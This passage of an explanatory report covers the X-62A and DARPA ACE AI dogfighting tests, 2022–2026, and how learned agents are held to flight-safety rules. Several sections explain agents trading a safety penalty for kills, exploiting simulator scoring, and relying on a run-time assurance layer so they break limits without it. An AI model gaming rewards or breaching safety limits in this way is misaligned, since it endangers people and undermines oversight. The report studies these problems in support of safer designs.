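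Adding sensor noise means the agents no longer have perfect information about their opponents. The simulator adds a random error to the true state before giving it to the agent, so the agent learns not to depend on exact numbers. A realistic version would also include delays and periods when the sensor loses the target. Delays matter most against a target crossing the attacker's path and less in a head-on attack. At 450 knots, a crossing target moves 76 feet in a tenth of a second, so at a range of 1,000 feet an agent using data that old would aim about 4° behind it.

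Calspan's L-39 flights were meant to give ACE better aircraft models. An official on the X-62A tests told AFRL that flight data was used to improve both the algorithms and the aircraft models, and Fortune (2024) reported that data from the X-62A went back into the simulator for the AI to learn from.

There is no comparable public evidence that the ACE agents of 2022 were trained with randomized parameters or sensor noise. Both methods were available, and the teams may have used them without reporting it, but we can count them only as proposals for these agents.

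The X-62A could also be made to behave more like the simulation. It imitated an F-16 during the December flights. If the model it followed was close to the one an agent had trained on, the aircraft would have responded much as the simulated one had, even where the X-62A's own response differed. That would have made the flights safer and more likely to succeed, but a weaker test of whether the agent could handle an aircraft its simulator had modeled badly.

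*BVR Sim* (2026) shows how much this kind of low-level control can matter, though only in simulation and outside ACE. A policy trained on a simulated F-16 flew four other aircraft without retraining. It won an average of 45.5% of its fights when each aircraft had a controller adjusted to it, but only 13.2% when all four used the F-16's controller settings. When an agent seems to transfer poorly to another aircraft, the cause may therefore be partly the controller that carries out its commands.

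### The flights of December 2022

AI agents first flew the X-62A in 12 test flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. ACE shared the flights with Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), an AFRL program. Engineers could switch between the two programs' software in minutes, and in several cases pilots completed tests for both within hours.

ACE's agents flew dogfights within visual range against computer-generated aircraft controlled by other AI agents, and AACO's flew one-on-one fights beyond visual range against a simulated adversary. The weapons in ACE's tests were also simulated, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). AFRL reported that both programs' agents also kept the aircraft inside real airspace boundaries while maneuvering.

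The ACE agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL. Shield AI bought Heron, which developed Falco, in 2021. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* refers to four companies, but APL is a university laboratory.

It is less clear how much of this software had learned to fight through training. An AACO official said that the program trained its agents in simulation before flying them. DARPA called the ACE software "AI agents" without explaining how each one worked, and the teams' earlier methods had differed considerably. For the AlphaDogfight Trials, PhysicsAI used a neural network that learned the patterns of a successful fight. EpiSci divided the problem into parts, from basic control up to tactics, and drew on a retired test pilot's expertise to solve each one. Heron relied on reinforcement learning, as did APL for its most advanced practice opponent. Any of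 the teams could have changed its approach by 2022, so the flights can't be assumed to have tested four agents trained with reinforcement learning.

Reports also differ on how long the agents flew. Lockheed Martin's announcement, in I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*, mentions a "17-plus hour flight by an AI agent". Trimble refers to flight tests over a 17-hour period. A single 17-hour flight is implausible for an F-16, so 17 hours was most likely the total flying time. Over 12 flights, that would average about 1.4 hours each, which is plausible for the aircraft.

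Hefron said the tests varied the starting conditions and the simulated opponents. He said the team had no major issues but did "encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal for a first move to live flight. DARPA did not say what the differences were or how large they were, and it gave no win rates for comparing the same agents in the simulator and in the air.

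The flights were good evidence that agents could control a real fighter through hard maneuvers, with real aerodynamics and real control delays. They were a much weaker test of tactics because the opponent was simulated, so an agent that had learned to exploit the simulator could have kept doing so in the air. The agent could not collide with the opponent or fly into its debris, and the computer that generated the opponent could report its exact position.

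AACO's engineers used the flights to revise their agents, sometimes flying a new version within hours. For ACE, DARPA held a trust event in simulators in late January 2023 and planned trust flights in the X-62A for later that year. ACE's agents first faced a real opponent in later flights against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced those flights in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

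## How learned agents were held to flight safety rules

In 2020 Falco sometimes flew within 100 feet of its opponent, apparently without penalty. An agent flying near a crewed aircraft has to stay at least 500 feet away, as pilots do. Practice dogfights are dangerous even between human pilots. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades.

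Developers can impose a safety rule by penalizing violations in the agent's reward, by limiting the commands it can give, or by adding run-time assurance, a separate system that overrides dangerous commands. A penalty works only if the agent learns from it, whereas command limits and run-time assurance apply in flight regardless of what the agent has learned.

### When a penalty is worth paying

Suppose a kill earns an agent 100 points and coming within 500 feet of the opponent costs it 40. In a head-on pass, the agent can break off early, which never violates the rule and leads to a kill 40% of the time. Or it can press the attack, which leads to a kill 70% of the time but violates the rule half the time. The expected rewards are

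breaking off: 0.4 × 100 = 40

pressing on: 0.7 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 50.

Training will therefore favor pressing on. A penalty of 100 would reverse this, because pressing on would then earn only 20. But against a better opponent, breaking off might lead to a kill only 10% of the time. It would then earn 10 points, and pressing on would again be the better choice. In general, the agent gains by taking the risk whenever

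(increase in the chance of a kill) × (value of a kill) > (chance of a violation) × (penalty).

No moderate penalty produces the behavior the designer wants in every situation. If continuing an attack raised the chance of a kill by 30 percentage points and led to a violation only once in 100 passes, the penalty would have to exceed 3,000 points to deter the agent. A penalty that large might teach an unskilled agent early in training to avoid the opponent altogether.

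Discounting weakens the penalty further. At the edge of gun range in a head-on pass, an agent is about 83 steps from crossing 500 feet. With PHANG-MAN's discount of 1% per step, the penalty would count for 43% of its nominal size.

### Limiting the commands

Some rules concern something that the agent controls almost directly. The G-force on an aircraft follows closely from the G-force commanded, so a designer can enforce a limit by clamping the command. With limits of 0.2 and 4 G, the aircraft receives

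max(0.2, min(4, u)),

where u is the agent's command. A request for 7 G becomes 4 G, and a request for 3 G passes through unchanged.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes September 2024 tests in which the X-62A flew with these same limits. A human pilot pulled hard on the stick to request far more than 4 G. The aircraft's G-force overshot the clamped command by fractions of a G, although the simplified model the clamp is based on allows no overshoot. A safety limit derived from a model therefore has a small sim-to-real gap of its own, and designers need to leave a margin for it.

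Developers often reserve hard limits for dangers that could destroy the vehicle. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) trained an agent in simulation, treated exceeding the permitted G-force as physical failure, and used a limit of this kind to determine which actions were allowed. The agent could recover from leaving its assigned range of altitude or speed, so the designers handled those limits through reward shaping and the control logic.

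A command limit could also enforce part of the Air Force's rule against head-on gun attacks by blocking any shot that would break it. But an agent trained without this limit might still fly straight at its opponent to set up a shot it could no longer take, so the limit would not make the pass itself safer.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

Clamping cannot enforce a separation rule, because the distance between two aircraft depends on how both are moving. The same hard turn may prevent a collision in one situation and cause one in another. Run-time assurance therefore predicts what a command would lead to. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual parts as a monitor, which tracks the aircraft and the proposed commands, and a backup controller, which can replace those commands with safe ones.

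The monitor has to act before the two aircraft are 500 feet apart. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. A situation is safe only if the vehicle can perform some maneuver that will keep it within the limit from then on.

Suppose an agent and a crewed aircraft approach nose to nose, each at 750 feet per second. The backup maneuver is a level 9 G turn to one side, which takes effect 0.3 seconds after the command because the aircraft has to roll first. Ten times a second, the system does the following:

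1. It predicts the paths of both aircraft if the agent's command applies for the next 0.1 seconds and the backup turn follows.
2. It compares the smallest distance along those paths with 500 feet.
3. If the distance is at least 500 feet, it lets the agent's command through. Otherwise it substitutes the backup turn immediately.

If the crewed aircraft flies straight on, the checks come out roughly as follows:

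| Distance now (feet) | Smallest predicted distance (feet) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 570 | The agent's command goes through |
| 3,450 | 510 | The agent's command goes through |
| 3,300 | 460 | The backup turn begins |

The turn that begins at 3,300 feet keeps the aircraft about 510 feet apart, as predicted at the 3,450-foot check. The system accepts a command only if the backup turn will still work at the next check, so a safe turn is always available. In this example, the system takes over before the agent comes within gun range, but a slow attack from behind would leave far more time to turn away.

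The guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts the crewed aircraft's path. If that aircraft accelerated toward the agent's side at just 1 G, it would reduce the separation by about 75 feet before the two passed, so the system would have to take over earlier. If it could turn toward the agent as hard as the agent could turn away, the backup turn would not guarantee separation. The system therefore has to assume some limit on the other pilot's maneuvers, which is more reasonable in training, where the pilot has to follow the same rules.

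Errors in measured positions also require extra margin. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied learned policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Its filter gives the agent worst-case positions for nearby traffic as inputs, instead of changing the agent's commands. The drones then slow down earlier and more often, sometimes when they don't need to.

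The example above switches completely from the agent to the backup. Other designs look for the safe command closest to the one the agent proposed. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) found that both kinds kept a simulated spacecraft safe, and that switching took less computing time. Guardrails, the system in the 2024 X-62A tests, blended the two commands:

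actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the margin that the backup maneuver would leave, and β sets how quickly the backup takes over as that margin shrinks. In the separation example, h would be the smallest predicted distance minus 500 feet. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have less than 1% of the control at a margin of 500 feet, about half at 70 feet, and full control at zero.

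Guardrails kept the aircraft within every limit in 14 tests over five flights, even though the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. These included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. The tests show that this kind of protection works on the aircraft that carried the ACE agents, but no test included an AI agent or a separation rule. The tests also took place a year after ACE's first dogfights with a crewed F-16.

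The closest published match to an ACE agent is a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024). It applied run-time assurance to a model of the X-62A built from flight data and flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. In one scenario, the X-62A headed toward another aircraft and the run-time assurance had to steer it away. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) had earlier analyzed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. The test plan included trying the run-time assurance with a scripted controller in place of the network. This is sensible because engineers can script a dangerous approach, while a well-trained agent might seldom make one.

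### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

F-16s already carried a system that works this way, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began installing in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain below. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system saved a student pilot in May 2016. He passed out in a turn of nearly 9 G, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor had called on him three times to recover by the time the system took over. It pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

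Valpiani described ACE's autonomy as building on systems such as Auto GCAS, but preventing a collision between two fighters is harder than preventing one with the ground. The ground doesn't move, and the aircraft can carry a map of it. Auto GCAS can also wait until the last moment to act, because a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into the ground. In a dogfight, pilots normally fly toward their opponent, so a system that took over too readily would disrupt the exercise.

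Auto GCAS is credible largely because its recovery maneuver is simple and engineers can test it separately from whatever is flying the aircraft. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) at Turkish Aerospace describe a system they designed for jet trainers in which the collision avoidance is itself learned. It may recover more efficiently than a fixed maneuver, but engineers would again have to establish that a learned system is safe.

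### Whether agents come to depend on the safety layer

An agent trained with run-time assurance may never learn to follow the safety rules, because the safety layer always steps in. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 880 agents trained to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. For docking, the safety rules set a maximum speed, with a lower limit near the target. The team trained ten agents in each configuration, using different random seeds, and tested each agent 100 times with the safety layer and 100 times without it.

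They found that agents sometimes came to depend on the layer. These are the docking results for agents that learned with PPO, the algorithm Heron chose for Falco, and a layer that predicted and switched as in the example above:

| Task | Penalty for triggering an override | Docked with the layer | Docked without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
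| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum agents succeeded every time with or without the layer. Agents that had trained in the same way also differed in how much they depended on the layer, so part of the dependence was due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that penalizing overrides made dependence less likely, but they did not test how large the penalty should be.

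An agent can have a high success rate without having learned the safety rule. With a different layer, which used a safe region defined in advance, agents trained without a penalty for overrides docked 85% of the time with the layer and 83% without it. Without the layer, however, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run, while agents trained with the same layer and a penalty did so in about one step out of 700. Similarly, counting a fighter agent's wins without the safety layer would not show how close it flew to its opponent.

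How the layer's corrections are recorded in the training data also matters. When the team recorded the safe substitute as the agent's own choice, the PPO agents in the same two-dimensional task never docked.

Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by penalizing violations and leaving the safety layer out of training. Those agents still broke a limit about once per run in the two-dimensional task, so they would have needed a safety layer in a real vehicle. The detailed findings may not apply to dogfights, because a docking target doesn't oppose the agent. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind PHANG-MAN, rarely learned to dock in any configuration, so the docking results provide little evidence about agents trained with it.

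Recent studies mostly examine how well an agent performs when the safety filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter need not lower the performance an agent eventually reaches. The proof concerns the end point of learning, which a real training run may not reach. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), simulated air taxis trained with a filter outperformed those trained without it on every measure. *FAITH* (2026) likewise reports that rewards fell when agents did not train through the filter, because they had not adapted to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in training and in use, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

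The advantage of training agents with a safety layer, rather than adding it afterward, may shrink with more training. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) tested simulated drones in narrow mazes. With the smallest training set, drones trained with the layer reached the goal in 102 of 108 runs, compared with 60 when the developers added it afterward. With larger training budgets, adding it afterward worked better.

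*Learning When to Act* (2026) found that agents controlling a pendulum, a cart and a quadrotor did worse without run-time assurance, and concluded that the reward alone could not replace it. But the experiment removed both the overrides and the penalty for triggering them at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

This is consistent with the work of Hamilton and colleagues. An agent can fly better with a safety layer because it trained with one, but fly dangerously if the layer fails or uses different limits. Developers can check for this by testing each agent with and without the layer in simulation, where a collision does no damage.

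### What officials disclosed about ACE

DARPA has said little about how it made ACE's agents follow safety rules, though it has said what the rules covered. In Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, the agency listed safety requirements such as staying within the aircraft's limits and avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft. It listed training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire as "ethical requirements". It claimed to have new methods for training agents to meet these requirements and for testing whether they did, but it didn't describe the methods.

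Valpiani defined trust in the program's agents by the same rules. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), he said that trust depended on whether an agent achieved the objectives of a dogfight while following pilots' established norms. This is a more demanding test than AlphaDogfight's scoring, which was based only on who won.

Officials' accounts suggest that the agents' developers combined several methods. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that training rewarded the agents for correct behavior and corrected them for mistakes, which suggests that it used penalties. Hefron, ACE's manager, told the magazine that the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" through structural overload, and that the team added them before live flight. Falco had reportedly stayed within the F-16's G limit in 2020, so Hefron may have meant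 other structural limits or later simulations. He did not say whether the new rules were penalties, command limits or both.

According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the team also encoded "safety algorithms" for the AI pilot and added fail-safes. These could have included run-time assurance to maintain separation, but no public account confirms this. The documented protections were the X-62A's automatic safety trip and its safety pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the military had historically prohibited machine learning in such systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control, which the safety pilots provided on the X-62A.

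These protections let the team change the software unusually fast. Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to Flying magazine, engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and flew them the next morning. Valpiani told Defense One that the team could upload changes while the aircraft waited to take off and could switch between versions of an agent during flight.

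Hobbs and colleagues explain that this can be reasonable because, if run-time assurance keeps the aircraft safe whatever the main controller does, engineers don't have to verify the main controller again each time it changes. They caution that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Their argument covers only changes to the agent, but the 100,000 lines were flight-critical software in general. A change to the safety system itself would need its own checks.

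Valpiani said that live dogfights began only after simulations showed that the agents were routinely safe. Officials have not said how many simulated fights an updated agent had to pass, who approved it, or whether an agent changed overnight had to repeat the full set of tests. The number of fights matters because an agent that breaks no rule in 300 independent fights could still break one in about 1% of fights (at 95% confidence). Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 fights without a violation, and the result would still apply only to situations that the simulator reproduced accurately.

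Such testing falls far short of certification. Valpiani told Breaking Defense that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" failures are those expected less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate no flight test program could demonstrate. Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a near-term route to certification because engineers could verify the simpler safety system instead of the neural network. Work on safety limits continued in April 2026, when the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" on the X-62A, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

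DARPA has not published the agents' penalties, the limits on their commands, the thresholds of the safety trip, or how often automatic protections changed or blocked an agent's commands. DARPA said the agents broke no training rules in the 2023 flights, and Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI in the dogfights. Both statements could be true whether the agents had learned the rules or automatic limits kept correcting them.

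## Dogfights against a crewed F-16, 2023–2024

In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA and the Air Force announced the fights in April 2024 and described them as the first of their kind. The agents now had a real, maneuvering opponent, but a data link gave them its position, so they did not have to find it.

### The flights and the build-up

The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE in three test windows between December 2022 and September 2023, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024). Many of these flights had no crewed opponent. AFRL counted 12 flights in December 2022, when the opponents were computer-generated. ACE shared those flights with AFRL's own program. If all 12 are among the 21, only nine remain for the April and September 2023 windows combined.

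The fights against the crewed F-16 lasted two weeks. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that some began with the X-62A at a disadvantage. The team started with defensive setups, moved on to offensive ones and finished with high-aspect setups, in which the two jets approached nose to nose. This order makes sense for safety, because when the agent defends, the human pilot behind it mostly controls how the two jets close. When the agent attacks, it has to judge the distance itself, and in a nose-to-nose pass neither side has much time to correct a mistake.

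Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, deputy commandant of the Test Pilot School, said the jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their closing speed, because Colonel Valpiani, the school's commandant, spoke of 1,200 miles per hour "of closure". Defense News reported it as the speed of the jets themselves. If it was the closing speed, each jet was flying at about 600 miles per hour, and at 2,000 feet they would have been 1.1 seconds from colliding if neither turned.

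Valpiani also mentioned putting aircraft within 500 feet of each other. He was explaining why dogfights require trust, so he may have meant the usual training limit rather than a distance the X-62A reached. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives stricter limits for flight tests of the company's agents, in which coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft or descending below 10,000 feet was grounds for a "knock-it-off" call.

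Two pilots sat in the X-62A, monitored its systems and switched between agents. Officials said the pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The aircraft's automatic "safety trips" may be part of the reason. According to The War Zone, they included code to help avoid midair collisions.

The agents in the September fights came from several teams and differed in design, and officials have not said which agents flew which fights. One team, formed in 2022 from a joint program of the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a liquid time-constant network. This is a neural network whose units respond faster or slower depending on the input. The team went from training to live flight within six months, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

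### How the agents knew where the opponent was

Both jets carried pods made by Cubic, which supplies air combat training systems. Each pod measured its aircraft's position and motion. The crewed F-16's pod sent its data over a link to the X-62A, whose computers passed it to the AI agent along with the X-62A's own state. Cubic (2024) confirms that the agent used the pods' data, which it calls "time space position information", to choose its maneuvers.

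At a briefing in April 2024, a reporter asked Lieutenant Colonel Hefron, who managed ACE, about this and pointed out that the AlphaDogfight agents had also known everything about their opponent. According to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Hefron replied that DARPA had known early in the program that perception would be difficult and had always planned to use a data link. He acknowledged that this might sound like "piping truth data" to the agent, but said the data was noisy and less clean than in a simulation. He saw the data link as a step toward agents that sense for themselves.

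Valpiani, at the same briefing, called it "perfect state data". The two descriptions are compatible if the agents always had an estimate of the F-16's position, speed and direction, but each estimate was slightly inaccurate. Officials have not published the size of the error or the delay, which both affect how well an agent can aim.

Valpiani defended the arrangement as a way to change one thing at a time. If an agent that tracked its opponent with a camera lost a fight, engineers would have to work out whether it had maneuvered badly or had maneuvered well toward the wrong place. With the data link, they could attribute most failures to the agent's flying or its tactics. Valpiani said they still found many differences from the simulations. Since the agents had nearly complete information about the opponent, poor tracking is unlikely to explain most of those differences. They must have come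 largely from the aircraft, the noise and delay in the data, or the way a human pilot fights.

The X-62A also had no practical alternative, because it lacked sensors that could track an opponent in every direction. The War Zone explains that a fighter's nose radar covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and a turning opponent soon leaves it. Cameras could cover the rest, but a single image does not directly show how far away an aircraft is or how fast it is closing. Position reports from other aircraft are too coarse at close range, where the tracks of friend and enemy can merge.

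Because the agents received their opponent's position over a data link, the flights could not show how they would fight if they could lose sight of it. A pilot who rolls so that the opponent disappears beneath the aircraft may not find it again in time, so pilots accept worse turns to keep it in view. An agent could make the same roll without losing track of the opponent. If the agents learned such maneuvers in simulation, the data link would have let them keep winning with them in the air. An enemy aircraft would not carry a pod to supply its position, and might also try to deceive whatever sensors the agents used instead.

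Hefron compared this limitation to a self-driving car that does well on its test track but fails in downtown San Francisco. He expected progress to come partly from VENOM, a separate Air Force project to convert six F-16s that could sense their surroundings. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, by an Air Force test pilot, also listed real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A did not offer. The X-62A has since used onboard sensors to follow targets (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

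It is less clear how much better informed the agents were than the F-16 pilot. Johns Hopkins APL, which built the software connecting the agents to the X-62A, says its communication links gave "both pilots" and the ground team a clear picture of what was happening. APL does not say whether the F-16 pilot had a display showing the X-62A's position or relied on eyesight and radar as usual.

### Judging a kill without firing

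Neither jet fired anything. Air forces have long used software to score practice shots, relying on pods that report each aircraft's position.

Hansen (2006), in *Pod testing set to improve Coalition and joint training*, describes an earlier US system whose pods recorded each aircraft's position, simulated the flight of any weapon a pilot "launched", and notified participants in real time whether it had hit. Paul Seidenman, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a similar system. When the pilot starts a simulated launch, the aircraft's weapons system alerts the pod, which selects the target and simulates the chosen weapon. If the weapon hits, the pod sends a "kill" message to the target's pod, and that pilot hears a recording that the aircraft has been hit.

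Software can score gunfire in the same way. It records where the aircraft's nose is pointing when the trigger is pressed, calculates where the rounds would be a fraction of a second later, and compares that with the target's position at that moment. Under this rule, the attacker must aim ahead of a crossing target, which the AlphaDogfight simulator's cone did not require.

Johns Hopkins APL developed the simulated weapons for ACE but has not published their rules. It may have modeled each burst or kept a scoring zone ahead of the nose, as in 2020. A zone would have let an agent exploit the scoring in flight as agents had in the 2020 simulation. Even a good model of the bullets would depend on the pods' accuracy. A 15-foot error, about half an F-16's wingspan, could turn a hit into a miss, although it would matter much less for a missile that explodes near its target.

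Simulated weapons also make winning less dangerous. A "killed" F-16 keeps flying under control, so the X-62A has no debris to avoid, and simulated hits on the X-62A don't affect its handling.

### The scores nobody has published

Officials declined to say how often the X-62A beat the F-16, and Valpiani cited "national security reasons". He said only that the agents "performed well in general". Hefron told Breaking Defense that asking who won did not necessarily capture the nuance of the testing. He told Defense News that the purpose was to show such agents could be tested safely.

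Hefron is right that a single win rate would mean little, because it would mix several agents, and mix fights the X-62A began behind its opponent with fights it began in the opponent's sights. Separate results for each agent and type of start would avoid this problem. They would also be the most useful evidence about the sim-to-real gap, because developers already had simulated results to compare them with. Before considering its agents ready for live flight, Shield AI expected them to get a kill in more than 90% of simulated offensive fights and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. If the same agents had achieved, say, 70% and 25% in the air, the difference would measure how much their skill depended on the simulator. Shield AI reports the targets but no live results.

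The web profile *AI-Enabled F-16 AFRL X-62A VISTA* says the X-62A won 5–0 in consecutive dogfights in September 2023, but no official account supports this. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the 5–0 score is from the AlphaDogfight finals of August 2020, when Falco beat Banger in a simulator. The confusion may come from a DARPA video about ACE that mentioned the agents' five-for-five record against human pilots. Defense News reports that this record was set in simulated F-16s.

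Brandon Tseng, a cofounder of Shield AI, told The War Zone in April 2024 that the company's fighter pilot agent had won 99.9% of its engagements. He did not name the opponents or say whether the fights were simulated. Establishing such a rate would take thousands of fights, so the figure can hardly describe the handful of live flights.

### Kendall's flight

On May 2, 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A while agents flew it against a crewed F-16. The flight lasted about an hour. An Associated Press reporter was allowed to watch, and her article, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader for a historic* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), reports speeds above 550 miles per hour, a force of 5 G and passes within 1,000 feet of the other jet. That distance is half the closest one released for September 2023 and equals Shield AI's limit,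 though the reporter's figure may be rounded.

Kendall described the flight a week later at a conference covered by DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). He went through "about 10 or a dozen" situations with three versions of the agents, pressing a button on the stick to start each one. The agent then maneuvered for a shot with a simulated short-range missile or gun. Hatch and Kozaitis write in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls, presumably meaning the flight controls. They also mention a "simulated threat", which must mean that the F-16 played an enemy, because Kendall and the Associated Press both describe a human opponent.

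The opposing pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience, and Kendall called the result "roughly an even fight". He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. His remark is the most specific public statement about how well the agents fought in the air, and it suggests a much closer contest than in 2020, but it is only an impression from the front seat. If the two sides had split 12 independent fights evenly, the agents' true chance of winning could have been anywhere from about 21% to 79% (at 95% confidence). Three agents were involved, so each flew only about four of the fights.

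The Associated Press also reported that some AI versions tested on the X-62A were already beating human pilots, but it gave no source or score. This may be consistent with Kendall's statement, since an agent evenly matched with a good pilot would win some fights.

The flight was partly a public show of confidence. The Air Force planned to buy more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft that would fly with AI, and Kendall was one of the plan's main advocates. After landing, he told the Associated Press that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he said humans would always oversee their use. The flight did not test that decision. The only other aircraft in the fight was designated in advance as the enemy, so the agents did not have to identify it, consider who else might be nearby or decide whether to attack at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects to leaving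 such decisions to sensors and software.

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, thought the flight showed steady progress from simulation to the physical world, where differences in humidity and wind make the transition hard. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, she also credited the agent with using the aircraft's sensors to make decisions. The agent did use the sensors that measured the X-62A's own flight, but the opponent's position probably came from the pods again, since Cubic's photograph of Kendall's flight shows them on both aircraft.

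### How the flights bear on the 2020 criticisms

The flights gave their strongest evidence on whether the agents could fly under real physics. Javorsek had worried in 2020 that Falco was relying on some digital artifact. An agent that relied on impossible turns would have failed in a real jet, and the agents of 2023 and 2024 flew well enough for Kendall to consider them a match for an experienced pilot. However, as in December 2022, the X-62A may have behaved more like the simulation than an ordinary fighter would. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, said that agents sent commands to it as if to a simulated model.

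The flights also removed the handicaps of Banger's virtual cockpit. The F-16 pilots flew real aircraft, saw directly rather than through a headset, and felt the physical strain of each turn. The agents did not feel that strain, but because the X-62A carried two people, they could not safely make turns beyond human tolerance.

Safety near another aircraft also improved. According to Shield AI, pilots in early test flights found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers added this constraint to its training. The company reports that precision and safety improved at once, but gives no figures.

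Shield AI doesn't give the rule, but a simple version might let an agent close by no more than a tenth of the remaining distance each second. At 3,000 feet it could close at up to 300 feet per second, and at 1,000 feet at only 100. It would always be at least ten seconds from a collision at its current closing speed, which would give it time to settle its aim. An agent that kept closing at 300 feet per second would have just over three seconds left at 1,000 feet.

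Shield AI presents this as an example of simulation not matching flight exactly. The agent may have closed too fast because the simulated jet was easier to control, or because its training did not penalize the danger enough. If the second explanation is right, the problem would resemble Falco's near-collisions in a milder form. Shield AI had bought the company that built Falco. In either case, pilots noticed the problem in the air after the agent's developers had not found it in simulated fights.

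The criticism about perfect information still mostly applied, since the noise in the pods' data was only a small step toward the uncertainty a real enemy creates. The criticism of the gun also still mostly applied, because the agents fired no real bullets and outsiders still cannot check how the software scored them. The results are unpublished, so it is also unclear how much skill the agents lost between simulation and flight.

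The flights provided the least evidence about the head-on gun attack, the tactic behind most of the controversy. Air Force training rules forbid it, and DARPA said the agents broke no training rules, so they presumably made their nose-to-nose passes without firing. The distances also suggest this. Under the 2020 formula, an attacker that breaks off at 2,000 feet does only 16% of the damage of one that holds its aim down to 500 feet. An agent that had learned to win with this attack, as Falco did, would have needed another way to beat the F-16.

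## Live sensors and more aircraft, 2025–2026

In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used target data from the jet's own infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft. The agents of 2023 had relied on a data link. The Air Force Test Pilot School called the tests HAVE HEAT, and Lockheed Martin (2026) reported 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38, a two-seat jet trainer, and AIN (2026) reported that a pilot was flying it.

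The X-62A carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared search and track sensor, beneath its fuselage. The pod tracked the T-38 and passed its data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into what Lockheed called "a tactical intercept position". Lockheed described this as a move from simulated target data to live sensor data, but the agents in the 2023 dogfights had already used real measurements, which the F-16 had to transmit.

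### Finding a target by its heat

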